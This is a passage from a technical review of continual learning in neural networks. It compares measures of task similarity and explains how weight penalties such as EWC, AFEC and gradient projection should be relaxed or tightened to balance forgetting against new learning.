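where the division is separate for each filter. With two filters, vectors of (9, 1) and (1, 9) give a distance of 0.78. Vectors of (9, 1) and (27, 3) give a distance of zero, because the tasks rely on the filters in the same proportions. The difference in size mainly reflects difficulty: uncertain predictions raise the Fisher information, so harder tasks have longer vectors.

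On tasks that require telling species apart, the distance broadly agreed with biological taxonomy. For choosing a pretrained network to fine-tune on a new task, Achille and colleagues adjust it to favour complex source tasks:

$$d(a\to b)=d(a,b)-0.15\,d(a,0)$$

Here $d(a,0)$, the distance of the source task from a trivial one, measures the source's complexity. A source with distance 0.30 from the target and complexity 0.8 scores 0.18, which is better than the 0.22 for a source with distance 0.25 and complexity 0.2. Choosing networks by their task embeddings came close to the best available choice with far less computation than trying them all.

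A learner can keep the vector for an old task and discard the task's data. But the vector describes the probe network, and the learner's own network may have solved the same task with different weights. The distance also ignores which label goes with which class. If task B swaps the labels of task A, the same filters matter to the same degree, so the distance is zero. A distance of zero is reasonable if each task has its own output layer, since a new layer can learn the swap, but the two tasks conflict completely if they share one.

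### LEEP and optimal transport

Transferability scores estimate how well a model trained on one task will do after fine-tuning on another. Nguyen, Hassner and colleagues (2020), in *LEEP*, introduced one that requires only a single pass of the new data through the old classifier. As *A Multi-Stage Attentive Transfer Learning Framework for Improving COVID-19 Diagnosis* (2021) gives it, the score is

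$$\text{LEEP}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sum_z P(y_i\mid z)\,N(x_i)_z$$

$N(x_i)_z$ is the probability the old classifier assigns to old class $z$ for new example $x_i$, and $P(y\mid z)$ is the probability of new label $y$ given old class $z$, estimated from the same predictions. The score measures how well the old classifier's outputs predict the new labels.

Suppose an old classifier separates cats from dogs with complete confidence. If the new task has the same labels, every logarithm is $\log 1$ and LEEP is 0, the highest possible score. Swapping the labels also gives 0, because "cat" now perfectly predicts "dog". If the new labels are unrelated to the old ones, each old class predicts them no better than chance and LEEP is $\log 0.5$, or about −0.69. Shuffling the pixels until the classifier's outputs are uninformative also gives about −0.69. LEEP therefore can't distinguish new features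 from new rules, although the two have very different consequences under an accurate weight penalty.

LEEP predicted both accuracy and speed of learning in transfer experiments. For transfer from ImageNet to CIFAR-100, its correlation with accuracy was up to 30% better than that of the best competing score. These experiments measured how useful old features are as a starting point, not whether the new task will have to change them.

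Optimal-transport distance compares the datasets themselves. It treats each dataset as a pile of examples and finds the cheapest way to move one pile onto the other:

$$d_{\text{OT}}=\min_\pi\sum_{i,j}\pi_{ij}\,c(i,j)$$

Here $c(i,j)$ is the cost of moving old example $i$ to new example $j$, and $\pi_{ij}$ is the amount moved. If the old examples lie at 0 and 1 on a line and the new ones at 3 and 4, with cost equal to distance, the result is 3. A version for labelled data adds to the cost a distance between the two examples' classes, computed from the images in each class. This version can compare tasks with different label names, but the distance between a task and the same task with two labels swapped is zero.

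Calculating the distance requires old data, or at least a summary of each old class, and a direct version compares every old example with every new one. The formula does not use the network's weights, so the distance does not show which weights the old task uses. If the cost function is symmetric, the distance is also the same whichever task comes first, but the harm a penalty does can depend on the order.

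### Error on a probe trial

A simpler approach is to try the old network on a few labelled examples of the new task before training begins. Hiratani uses this probe error to control activity gating, in which each task uses only some of the network's inputs. The probability of keeping the old task's gates is

$$1-\frac{\epsilon_{\text{probe}}}{\epsilon_0}$$

where $\epsilon_0$ is the error before any learning. A probe error of 20% of that initial error gives an 80% chance of reusing the gates, while an error above $\epsilon_0$ would make the formula negative, which in practice has to mean no reuse. Compared with choosing new gates at random, this improved average transfer in the linear model and reduced retention only slightly. In the digit experiments it also improved transfer when few units were active, especially if the tasks had similar rules.

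The probe error does respond to reversed labels, because it measures how far the network's outputs are from the new task's labels. But it only works when the tasks share an output layer, and a given error can have several causes. In the linear model, for example, tasks with unrelated features have the same probe error as tasks with identical features and half-related rules.

| Measure | Old data needed | Main cost | Detects reversed labels |
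|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient alignment | Yes | Gradients for both tasks | With a shared output layer |
| Importance-weighted gradient | No | Gradient for the new task | With a shared output layer |
| Task2Vec | No, only a vector per task | Training an output layer and computing its Fisher information | No |
| LEEP | No | One pass through the old classifier | No |
| Optimal transport | Yes, or class summaries | Matching old and new examples | No |
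| Probe error | No | A few predictions | Yes |

### Inputs, relevant features and rules

For networks with a shared output layer, Shan and colleagues derive measures of similarity from a theory of forgetting. They reuse each task's rule vector, $V_1$ or $V_2$, from their work on task-specific outputs, and compare tasks in three ways:

- Input overlap, $\gamma_{\text{feature}}$, is the extent to which the two tasks' examples occupy the same directions among the features, regardless of labels.
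- Relevant-feature overlap, $\gamma_{\text{RF}}=V_2^T\mathcal{P}_{12}V_2$, is the extent to which the rules rely on those shared directions. The matrix $\mathcal{P}_{12}$ picks them out.
- Rule agreement, $\gamma_{\text{rule}}=V_2^T\mathcal{P}_{12}V_1$, is the extent to which the two rules match within the shared directions. It lies between $-\gamma_{\text{RF}}$ and $\gamma_{\text{RF}}$.

For an extremely wide network under a very strong plain L2 penalty, a simplified version of the theory gives the error on task 1 after training on task 2 as

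$$\text{forgetting}=2(\gamma_{\text{RF}}-\gamma_{\text{rule}})$$

On this scale, a network that always outputs zero has an error of 1. The first three rows below follow from the definitions, and the last two use invented values.

| Task 2 compared with task 1 | $\gamma_{\text{feature}}$ | $\gamma_{\text{RF}}$ | $\gamma_{\text{rule}}$ | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
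| Same images, unrelated labels | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Same images, reversed labels | 1 | 1 | −1 | 4 |
| Same background, different relevant objects | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Some shared objects, similar rules | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

In the reversed case, the network now outputs −1 where task 1 requires 1, so it is off by 2 and the squared error is 4.

Shan and colleagues tested the formula on their CIFAR-100 tasks with random labels, in which some images were labeled 1 or −1 and the rest, the distractors, were labeled 0. The formula accurately predicted forgetting for every mix of shared images, shared distractors and changed labels. Input overlap had no effect on forgetting. Two tasks can share most of their images without interfering if the shared images are distractors.

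The formula also held on standard benchmarks, where it helps explain something Hiratani's linear model does not: why networks forget shuffled-pixel tasks. In Shan and colleagues' networks, heavy shuffling brought rule agreement close to zero but left some overlap in the relevant features, so forgetting increased with the share of pixels shuffled. Deeper networks reduced the conflict and forgot less after learning one more task.

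Over longer sequences, conflict between neighbouring tasks is not enough to predict forgetting. Shan and colleagues found that the error on the first task rises towards a ceiling:

$$F_t\approx F_{\max}\left(1-e^{-(t-1)/\tau}\right)$$

Among sequences with little conflict, similar tasks reached their ceiling quickly, while dissimilar tasks approached theirs more slowly. In the example shown, the ceiling was higher for dissimilar tasks.

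### Why forgetting need not rise with dissimilarity

*Toward Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Nguyen, Achille and colleagues, 2019) was an early attempt to link task similarity to performance. It added up the Task2Vec distances between consecutive tasks in a sequence and, surprisingly, found little or no correlation between this total and the error after the last task. When a fixed set of tasks was reordered, so that total difficulty stayed the same, the correlation was sometimes negative. Total difficulty, however, was strongly correlated with error for some methods.

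Dissimilar pairs of tasks may still be harmful despite the negative correlations, because reordering a fixed set of tasks also changes how far apart the similar ones are in the sequence. Lin, Ju and colleagues (2023) prove in *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning* that, for a linear model learning four or six tasks of two kinds, strictly alternating between the kinds causes the least forgetting. Alternating maximises the differences between neighbouring tasks, but it also lets the model practise both kinds regularly.

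With only two tasks, Lin and colleagues find that forgetting does rise steadily with dissimilarity, which they define as the squared distance between the tasks' correct weights, $w_1^*$ and $w_2^*$. Without noise, for a model with $p$ weights and $n$ examples per task, expected forgetting is

$$-\frac{n}{p}\left(1-\frac{n}{p}\right)\lVert w_1^*\rVert^2+\frac{n}{p}\lVert w_2^*-w_1^*\rVert^2$$

With 50 examples, 100 weights and correct weight vectors of length 1, forgetting is −0.25 for identical tasks, 0.75 for unrelated ones and 1.75 for opposite ones. The negative value means training on the second task improved performance on the first.

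With four tasks, forgetting can fall as the first two become less alike, even though their distances from the others stay the same. The formula behind this result suggests that forgetting falls because the model learns task 2 less well and so has less performance to lose. With 50 examples per task and 100 weights, adding 1 to the squared distance between tasks 1 and 2 raises their combined final error by 0.1875, but it raises the error on task 2 immediately after training on it by 0.25. Forgetting falls only when there are fewer than about 2.6 weights per example. With more, greater distance increases forgetting. Final error averaged over all tasks always rises with dissimilarity in this model, so forgetting alone is the wrong quantity to minimise.

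Lin and colleagues trained an image network to judge whether a digit belonged to a set chosen for each task. More overlap between the sets reduced forgetting when there were two tasks, but when there were four, more overlap between the first two sets increased it.

Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, reach a different conclusion because they vary the inputs and assume that one set of weights solves every task. Their measure is the angle between the directions that the two tasks' inputs occupy. After one pass through both tasks, with a single angle $\theta$ between them, worst-case forgetting averaged over the two is

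$$\frac{1}{2}\cos^2\theta\,(1-\cos^2\theta)$$

Forgetting of the first task is zero when the angle between the two tasks is 0° or 90°, and highest at 45°, where it is 0.125. At 0° the tasks constrain the same weights in compatible ways, and at 90° they constrain separate directions. At angles in between, fitting the second task disturbs the first.

Which of two task pairs causes more forgetting can depend on how often training repeats them. Each further pass moves the weights closer to the shared solution, but slowly if the angle is small. After ten cycles through the two tasks, worst-case forgetting peaks at 0.009, at an angle of about 13°, and is below one millionth at 45°.

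Forgetting also depends on how many spare weights the model has. In *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Over-Parameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting*, Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues (2024) study a linear version of shuffled pixels, in which the second task randomly rotates a share $\alpha$ of the input directions and keeps the labels. Worst-case expected forgetting approaches $\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^2$ when the model has far more weights than it needs, and $2\alpha$ when it has no spare weights.

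| Share of directions rotated | Many spare weights | No spare weights |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.035 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 0.063 | 1 |
| 75% | 0.035 | 1.5 |
| 100% | 0 | 2 |

Goldfarb and colleagues reconcile this with Evron and colleagues' result by pointing out that the angle between the original and completely changed inputs depends on the number of dimensions. In thousands of dimensions, a random rotation makes an input almost perpendicular to the original, and perpendicular tasks don't interfere. In two dimensions, the typical angle is closer to 45°, where interference is greatest.

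Their experiments with shuffled digits showed a weaker version of this pattern. Networks with 400 units per layer forgot most when the shuffled square was about 16 to 24 pixels wide in a 28-pixel-wide image. In networks with only 20 units per layer, partial and complete shuffling caused similar amounts of forgetting.

Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021), in *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, also found the most forgetting at intermediate similarity, in a nonlinear network with a separate output layer for each task. A separate "teacher" network with one hidden unit generated the answers for each task, and the "student" network trained on them had two hidden units, enough to learn both tasks. They measured similarity as the cosine between the teachers' hidden weights. They suggest that the student network can easily use separate units for unrelated teachers, but has trouble doing so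 for partly correlated ones.

Greater similarity between the tasks made the student learn the second task faster at first. Later, students whose two tasks were similar got stuck on a plateau, while those with nearly unrelated tasks learned the second task well. Students that started from random weights did not get stuck. Without a weight penalty, earlier training can therefore hinder learning of a similar task more than learning of a dissimilar one.

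In larger networks, Lee and colleagues varied the similarity of hidden features and output weights separately. Peak forgetting was lowest when the tasks had unrelated features and identical output weights, but forgetting at the end of training was lowest when both were identical. Learning an identical task with a new output layer temporarily disturbed the old features before training restored them. The amount of forgetting measured for a single pair of tasks can therefore depend on when in training it is measured.

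### Predicting the cost of a penalty

The amount of forgetting without a penalty is a poor predictor of how much a penalty will hinder new learning. In Hiratani's linear model, learning a second task with unrelated features causes no forgetting even without a penalty, but a plain L2 penalty still limits learning of that task. Shan and colleagues' conflict score, $\gamma_{\text{RF}}-\gamma_{\text{rule}}$, would be zero both for such a pair and for two identical tasks, although L2 need not hinder learning of the second task when the tasks are identical.

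EWC's diagonal approximation widens the gap between predicting forgetting and predicting the harm done by the penalty. In the earlier example, the old loss depends only on the sum of two weights, and task B is best at (4, −4). Moving there causes no forgetting, but the importance-weighted gradient sum is 32. EWC leaves a new loss of 4, again an eighth of the sum. The sum overestimates forgetting but still predicts the penalty's harm correctly, because both the sum and the penalty use the diagonal approximation.

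Under plain L2, the probe error is also a useful predictor. In the linear model, the penalty leaves a fixed share of the error present at the start of task 2, so the probe error predicts exactly how much will remain at a given $\lambda$. It does not predict the best $\lambda$, which can be zero if the two tasks' features are unrelated and substantial if they are identical, even when the probe error is the same. Under the exact Fisher matrix, the probe error doesn't predict the remaining error either, because that also depends on whether the features are new.

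Of these measures, $\gamma_{\text{sim}}$ appears to have been tested most directly against harm from a penalty. Shan and colleagues use it for networks with task-specific outputs, and it predicted when a very strong uniform penalty would prevent a network from generalising on the new task. Their three measures for shared outputs predict forgetting. They derived those measures for very wide networks, where they found that earlier tasks had little effect on new learning. The LEEP experiments concern ordinary transfer. Nguyen and colleagues used final error, which combines forgetting with poor initial learning, so their correlations cannot isolate the harm from a penalty.

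Task similarity may be even harder to assess with Fisher-based measures in large pretrained models. Ning and colleagues' results suggest that the most important neurons in a language model are barely specific to any one task. If the same is true of whole importance vectors, most pairs of tasks would look similar when their vectors are compared.

The most direct measurement is to train on the new task. Achille and colleagues define a transfer distance as the relative change in final error when training starts from an old solution instead of a standard one. Adapted to penalties, it would be

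$$\frac{\text{error with the penalty}-\text{error without it}}{\text{error without it}}$$

with both runs starting from the same old weights. Nguyen and colleagues object to measuring task similarity by training, because the result depends on the model and the algorithm. For this purpose that dependence is an advantage, since the cost of a penalty depends on them too. Two full training runs are too expensive for routine use, but across a set of controlled task pairs they would show which of the cheaper scores predicts the cost.

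## Rules for relaxing the penalty

Researchers disagree about which way to adjust a weight penalty when the next task is unlike the old ones. In *AFEC*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue that if two tasks are too different, remembering the old one precisely interferes with learning the new one, so the network should loosen the penalty and deliberately forget part of the old task. In *Continual Instruction Tuning for Large Multimodal Models*, He, Guo and colleagues (2023) instead tighten the penalty on weights that matter to dissimilar old tasks and loosen it on weights that matter to similar ones.

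He and colleagues base their rule on an experiment in which they trained a model on every pair of their tasks, one task after the other. Pairs of tasks with a similar form, such as two kinds of question answering about images, usually caused less forgetting and transferred better. On this view, an old task needs less protection when the new task is similar to it, and the new task can make good use of the weights they share.

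### Different goals call for opposite rules

In the one-weight model, each side is right for a different goal. Let every curvature and importance weight be 1, and let the new task's best weight be a distance $d$ from the anchor. Training again moves the weight a fraction $1/(1+\lambda)$ of that distance, and each task's loss is half the squared distance from its own best weight.

| Goal | Suitable $\lambda$ at $d=1$ | Suitable $\lambda$ at $d=4$ |
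|---|---|---|
| New-task loss of at most 0.5 | Any | At most 1/3 |
| Old-task loss of at most 0.5 | Any | At least 3 |
| Lowest sum of the two losses | 1 | 1 |

When the new task is far from the old one, a learner has to loosen the penalty to reach a given standard on the new task, but tighten it to keep a given standard on the old one. As derived earlier, the distance between the tasks does not affect the penalty strength that minimizes the sum of their losses.

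At $d=4$, no $\lambda$ meets both limits, because the weight would have to lie within 1 of two points that are 4 apart. When $d$ exceeds 2, the tasks need separate weights, and adjusting the penalty only affects which task fails.

The penalty that minimises average loss over all tasks gets stronger as the sequence grows. If ten old tasks share the same best weight, the lowest average loss over eleven tasks requires $\lambda=10$, since the new task is only one of eleven. But a weaker penalty can lower the average loss when the current one resists changes that would not harm the old tasks. In Hiratani's linear model, this is why a plain L2 penalty should be weaker when the tasks share fewer features.

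### Weighting the penalty by similarity

He et al. tested their rule on large multimodal models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. For each task, they separately average the embeddings (lists of numbers that summarise content) of the images, instructions and correct outputs. They score the new task's similarity to each old task on all three averages, standardise each set of scores across the old tasks, and multiply the three results to get an overall similarity $s$ for each old task.

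The method assigns each weight to the old task for which it was most important, and stores only that highest importance, $r_k^{\max}$. The penalty on the new task is

$$\lambda\sum_k\left(1-s_{\ell(k)}\right)r_k^{\max}\left(\theta_k-\bar\theta_k\right)^2$$

where $\ell(k)$ is the old task that weight $k$ belongs to and $\bar\theta_k$ is the weight's value before training on the new task. At a similarity of 0.8, a fifth of the penalty remains. Keeping the maximum also stops importance from adding up over a long sequence, which He and colleagues say discourages later learning.

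One sequence of five tasks started from BLIP2, a model with no instruction training, and another added four tasks to InstructBLIP, which had already been trained on many tasks together. The scores mix accuracy with a caption measure that can exceed 100.

| Starting model | Method | Final average | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP2 | No penalty | 45.56 | 49.22 |
| | EWC | 58.75 | 25.76 |
| | EWC with similarity weights | 58.96 | 23.18 |
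| InstructBLIP | No penalty | 59.25 | 21.09 |
| | EWC | 69.99 | 8.24 |
| | EWC with similarity weights | 71.48 | 5.75 |

The similarity weights reduced forgetting, but they also seem to have reduced new learning somewhat. In the BLIP2 sequence, the mean of the model's best scores on each task is 84.9 without a penalty, 79.4 with EWC and 77.5 with similarity weights. These means are calculated by adding four fifths of the forgetting to the final average. The InstructBLIP sequence shows a smaller drop. The rule therefore helped protect old tasks, but these results give no reason to use it when the priority is learning the new one.

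The formula as printed is also flawed because standardised scores can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Scores of 1.5, 1.2 and 1 multiply to 1.8, which makes the factor $1-s$ equal to −0.8, so the penalty term decreases as the weight moves away from its anchor. Two negative scores multiply to a positive one, so an old task with unusually different images and instructions can still count as similar. The rule needs some limit on the scores to work as described.

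He and colleagues attribute the improvement to the similarity information because replacing the factor $1-s$ with a constant 0.5 gave much worse results. But that constant halves the penalty everywhere, which may have made it too weak. A comparison with the best-performing constant would show whether similarity helps.

### Lowering λ until the network learns the new task

De Lange, Aljundi and colleagues (2019), in *A continual learning survey*, set $\lambda$ by trial, without old data or a similarity score. For each new task, their procedure has three steps:

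1. Train a copy of the old network on the new task without a penalty, at several learning rates. Keep the learning rate that gives the best validation accuracy, $A^*$.
2. Train the old network at that learning rate with a high $\lambda$.
3. If the new accuracy is below $(1-p)A^*$, multiply $\lambda$ by $\alpha$ and repeat step 2.

The experiments used $p=0.2$ and $\alpha=0.5$, so the network had to reach 80% of the unpenalised accuracy and each failure halved $\lambda$. For EWC, $\lambda$ started at 400.

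Suppose that the unpenalised copy reaches 90%, which makes the target 72%. With invented accuracies, the search might go as follows:

| $\lambda$ | New task | Old task | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 55% | 88% | 71.5% | Halve $\lambda$ |
| 200 | 63% | 86% | 74.5% | Halve $\lambda$ |
| 100 | 70% | 81% | 75.5% | Halve $\lambda$ |
| 50 | 76% | 72% | 74% | Stop |

The search stops at 50, although 100 gives a better average, because it has no data from the old task and cannot take that average into account. With the five learning rates that De Lange and colleagues tried, finding this $\lambda$ takes nine training runs. The lower value carries over to later tasks, and the procedure never raises it again. One very dissimilar task can therefore weaken protection for the rest of the sequence.

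The search avoids a problem with fixed values of $\lambda$, whose effect depends on how an implementation computes the Fisher information. If the importance weights are all ten times too small, a search that starts high enough still ends at a suitable penalty. Its reference model also starts from the old weights, so any shortfall comes from the penalty rather than from other effects of earlier training. But the margin is so generous that a model that reaches 75% on a similar task at $\lambda=400$ passes immediately, even though it could have reached 90%.

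On ten tasks of randomly chosen classes from Tiny ImageNet, EWC with this search had a final average accuracy of 42.4% and forgetting of 7.5 points, compared with 21.3% and 26.9 points without a penalty. PackNet, which reserves separate weights for each task, reached 49.1%. The gap between EWC and PackNet was much wider on eight very different datasets, ranging from flowers and cars to letters and house numbers, where EWC reached 42.0% and PackNet reached 64.9%.

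The learning rate may explain part of that gap. The first step picks the rate that works best on the new task, and a high rate can move the weights far from their anchors. When De Lange and colleagues allowed only low learning rates on the eight datasets, the penalty methods forgot less and PackNet became less accurate. Those rates came from earlier work that had tuned them on validation data from every task, which a continual learner would not have.

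### Active forgetting

AFEC takes its name and inspiration from fruit flies, which actively forget old associations that conflict with new ones. It begins with the same Bayesian formula as EWC but replaces the posterior after task A with a mixture,

$$p(\theta\mid D_A)^{1-\beta}\,p(\theta)^{\beta}$$

where $p(\theta)$ is the belief about the weights before any training. A forgetting factor $\beta$ of 0 keeps everything from task A, and a factor of 1 discards it. Taking logarithms multiplies EWC's penalty by $1-\beta$, so if the original belief is nearly flat, the mixture amounts to EWC with a smaller $\lambda$.

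The practical method looks different. For each new task, it first trains a second set of weights, $\theta_e$, on that task alone and computes their Fisher information, $F_e$. It then trains the main network with pulls towards both the old weights and the new ones:

$$L_B(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_iF_{A,i}(\theta_i-\theta^*_{A,i})^2+\frac{\lambda_e}{2}\sum_iF_{e,i}(\theta_i-\theta^*_{e,i})^2$$

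In the one-weight model, $\theta^*_e$ is the new task's best weight $b$ and $F_e$ is its curvature $h$, so the last term is $\lambda_e$ times the new loss. The minimum is the same as under EWC with penalty strength $\lambda/(1+\lambda_e)$, so setting $\lambda_e=1$ is equivalent to halving $\lambda$.

Wang and colleagues searched extensively for good settings for every method and still found that AFEC did better than EWC. This suggests that AFEC's extra term has an effect in real networks that tuning EWC can't reproduce. The table shows average accuracy after all tasks, with task-specific output layers.

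| Tasks | EWC | AFEC | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, a different category in each task | 51.74% | 55.24% | 3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, random classes | 69.18% | 72.29% | 3.11 |
| CIFAR-10, then CIFAR-100 | 77.75% | 81.25% | 3.50 |
| Bird species, pretrained network | 80.92% | 82.04% | 1.12 |
| ImageNet-100 | 73.82% | 75.46% | 1.64 |

Forgetting was about the same as under EWC, so the gain came from better learning of new tasks. The main network probably learned them better because the second set of weights provides a specific target solution, which a smaller $\lambda$ would not. The method requires training on every task twice, although the second set can be discarded afterwards.

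These results are the best evidence in this section that relaxing the penalty can beat a well-tuned fixed $\lambda$. They don't show that the relaxation should depend on task similarity. AFEC's strength setting is also chosen by search, and the gain was as large on the sequence where earlier tasks helped most as on the one where they helped least.

Wang and colleagues also built two tasks that share features but have different rules. In the first, the network had to place each of CIFAR-10's ten classes at a given angle around a circle. The second rearranged the classes. For one type of network, average accuracy over the two tasks was 46.5% without a penalty, 82.0% with EWC and 86.1% with AFEC. Stronger EWC penalties improved performance on the first task but worsened it on the second.

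On sequences of eight Atari games, loosening the penalty could not have fully restored the ability to learn new games, because even without any penalty, networks that had learned earlier games scored 31–54% lower on new ones than networks with random starting weights. AFEC raised EWC's scores on new games by 28–51%.

### Loosening after a detected change

A learner can also decide when to forget by asking how surprising the new data is. Li, Boyd and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting and Adapting to Irregular Distribution Shifts in Bayesian Online Learning*, compare two hypotheses for each new batch. If nothing has changed, the old posterior serves as the starting belief, as in EWC. If something has changed, the method first divides the posterior's variance by a number $\beta$ between 0 and 1, which is unrelated to AFEC's forgetting factor. In EWC's terms, this multiplies $\lambda$ by $\beta$.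 The probability of a change is

$$m=\sigma\left(\log\frac{p(\text{new data}\mid\text{change})}{p(\text{new data}\mid\text{no change})}+\xi_0\right)$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts the total to a probability and $\xi_0$ expresses how likely changes are in general.

For example, let the old belief about a weight have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A new batch gives an estimate of the weight, also with a variance of 1. With $\beta=0.1$ and both hypotheses equally likely beforehand, the results are:

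| Estimate from the new batch | Probability of a change | Penalty | Weight after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | Full | 0.5 |
| 4 | 92% | One tenth | 3.64 |

The penalty loosens once the estimate is more than about 2 from the old mean. The weight then moves ten elevenths of the way to the estimate instead of halfway. Online EWC's fixed decay would loosen the penalty by the same factor regardless of that distance.

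A single noisy batch can look like a change. Li and colleagues therefore also describe a version that keeps several possible histories of changes and drops the less plausible ones as more data arrives. This helps distinguish a real change in the solution from a chance deviation, which is not possible from one dissimilar task alone.

The method suits problems in which old conditions no longer apply. Li and colleagues tested it on data such as electricity prices and malware characteristics, where the aim is to predict current data. If the model still has to perform old tasks, a detected change is a poor reason to forget them. The method also removes the same amount of information in every direction, so it loosens weights that only the old task needs as well as those the new task must change.

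### A bound that favours no penalty

Hu, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma*, conclude that the best $\lambda$ depends on the distances between task solutions. Their subject is how to remove the influence of old data from a model that learns tasks in sequence, but they first derive an upper bound on the error under a plain L2 penalty. For two tasks with the same curvature $\mu$ in every direction and plenty of data, the bound is

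$$\frac{L}{2}\left[(1-\rho^2)d_{12}+\rho^2(d_{01}+d_{02})\right],\qquad \rho=\frac{\lambda}{\mu+\lambda}$$

Here $L$ is a limit on the slope of the loss, $d_{12}$ is the distance between the two solutions, and $d_{01}$ and $d_{02}$ are their distances from the starting weights. Collecting the terms in $\rho^2$ gives

$$\frac{L}{2}\left[d_{12}+\rho^2(d_{01}+d_{02}-d_{12})\right]$$

By the triangle inequality, $d_{01}+d_{02}-d_{12}$ cannot be negative. Since $\rho$ rises with $\lambda$, a stronger penalty raises the bound, or leaves it unchanged if the starting point lies on the straight line between the two solutions. Minimizing the bound therefore never gives a reason to choose a positive $\lambda$ over $\lambda=0$.

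The penalty strength that minimizes the bound does not always minimize the true error. Suppose a single weight starts at 0 and the two tasks' solutions are at 3 and 5. The bound is lowest without a penalty, which leaves the weight at 5. But the sum of the two losses is lowest at 4, and the weight ends there when $\lambda=\mu/2$. If the weight starts at 3 instead, the best value is $\lambda=\mu$.

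Hu and colleagues may therefore be right that the starting point matters, although their bound doesn't prove it. It matters in this example because the penalty also holds the weight back during the first task. Multiplying all the distances by ten doesn't change either of the best values, so the example gives no reason to loosen or tighten the penalty just because tasks are far apart.

### Relaxing a hard constraint

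Some methods forbid harmful changes instead of penalising them. Gradient projection memory (GPM) stores the directions that old tasks' inputs occupy in each layer and only allows weight changes at right angles to them. If $\Delta W$ is the change in a layer's weights and $x$ is an old input to that layer, then $\Delta W x=0$, so the layer's output for $x$ stays the same. This is like having an infinitely strong penalty on changes along the stored directions and no penalty on changes at right angles to them.

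Lin, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *TRGP*, show with two examples that such a constraint does the most harm when tasks share inputs. In the first, the new task's inputs are the old inputs with their signs reversed, while the labels stay the same and the tasks share an output layer. The network would need to reverse its weights, but every useful change lies in a direction the constraint forbids, so it learns nothing. In the second, the two tasks' inputs are at right angles, and the network learns the new task as freely as without the constraint. Lin and colleagues call the first pair of tasks strongly correlated. The new task in that pair has familiar features but requires new responses to them.

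Trust region gradient projection (TRGP) relaxes the constraint for tasks with overlapping inputs. In each layer, it computes the new task's gradient $g$ before training and measures how much of it lies in the directions of each old task $j$. The old task counts as related if

$$\lVert\text{Proj}_j(g)\rVert\ge\epsilon\lVert g\rVert$$

TRGP, by Lin and colleagues, selects the one or two most closely related old tasks. It leaves their protected weights unchanged but learns a small matrix that rescales them for the new task only. If the old task needs a value of 3 in some direction and the new task needs −3, the matrix multiplies it by −1 for the new task, while the old task still uses 3. He and colleagues also relax protection for related tasks, but they allow the old weights themselves to change.

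| Tasks | EWC | GPM | TRGP | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled digits, 10 tasks | 89.97% | 93.91% | 96.34% | 96.70% |
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 68.80% | 72.48% | 74.46% | 79.58% |
| Five different datasets | 88.64% | 91.22% | 93.56% | 91.54% |
| MiniImageNet, 20 tasks | 52.01% | 60.41% | 61.78% | 69.46% |

These are final averages, but we can use the reported forgetting to estimate how well each method learned new tasks. On CIFAR-100, GPM and TRGP forgot equally little, so the whole two-point gain came from better learning of new tasks. On shuffled digits, less than one point of the 2.4-point gain came from new learning, and the rest came from reduced forgetting. This fits Lin and colleagues' argument, since CIFAR-100 tasks have similar inputs and shuffled-digit tasks do not, although the datasets also differ in other ways.

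The relationship between tasks also varied from layer to layer. On CIFAR-100, choosing related tasks separately for each layer gave 74.46% accuracy, compared with 73.25% when making one choice for the whole network. A single $\lambda$ based on one overall similarity score cannot reflect differences between layers.

### Giving a task its own module

When two tasks need incompatible weights, no penalty strength can serve both, but a separate module can. PackNet does this inside a fixed-size network by training on a task, removing the least important of the newly trained weights, and freezing the rest. The network can use the frozen weights for later tasks but can't change them, so learning a new task doesn't reduce performance on old ones, however different the new task is.

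This protection takes up capacity. De Lange and colleagues found that PackNet typically learned new tasks less well than other methods because only part of the network was still free, but did better over the whole sequence because it forgot nothing. Training took about 2.4 times as long as with EWC. For each task, PackNet stores one bit per weight to mark which weights belong to it, while EWC stores two numbers per weight regardless of the number of tasks. If each number takes 32 bits, PackNet needs less extra storage until the 64th task. PackNet must also be told which task an input belongs to, whereas a penalised network can share one output layer across tasks.

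Adding new units avoids the limit on capacity but enlarges the network. On 20 tasks from CIFAR-100, Lin and colleagues compared TRGP with four methods that expand the network. Those methods reached 50.8–56.8% accuracy with networks 1.3 to 2.7 times the original size. TRGP reached 58.3% without enlarging the network, though it must store the old tasks' directions and scaling matrices. Using a separate network for each task gave 61.0% accuracy but took 20 times the original size.

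A third option is to keep capacity free in a network of fixed size. *Group and Exclusive Sparse Regularization-based Continual Learning of CNNs* (Tousside, Mohr and Frochte, 2022) penalises changes to important filters and pushes unimportant ones towards zero, then resets the unimportant ones for later tasks. The penalty on important filters worked satisfactorily by itself on five tasks, but on a sequence of 25 the network quickly became poor at learning new ones. Both penalty strengths are fixed, so the method frees capacity for every task regardless of how similar it is to earlier ones.

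He et al. compared their similarity-weighted penalty with separate modules on the same tasks. With separate modules, each task gets its own projection layer, which passes image information to the language model, and everything else stays frozen. In the BLIP2 sequence, separate modules reached a final average of 80.7, compared with 59.0 for the penalty. In the InstructBLIP sequence, the difference was only 1.5 points. Broad earlier training seems to reduce the need for separate modules, as it reduces the harm from weight penalties.

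Modules worked least well on similar tasks, because the model often selected the wrong module. It selected the right one for 99.9% of examples from a captioning task but for only 58.1% from VQA v2, a set of questions about images that closely resembles GQA, another set in the sequence. Selecting the right module every time would have raised accuracy on VQA v2 from 66.0% to 70.1%.

He et al. suggest adding a module only when a new task is unlike all the old ones. Accuracy on GQA was 47.3% with the unchanged VQA v2 module and 50.5% with a separate GQA module. Training the VQA v2 module further on GQA raised GQA accuracy to 52.8% but lowered VQA v2 accuracy from 66.0% to 59.9%.
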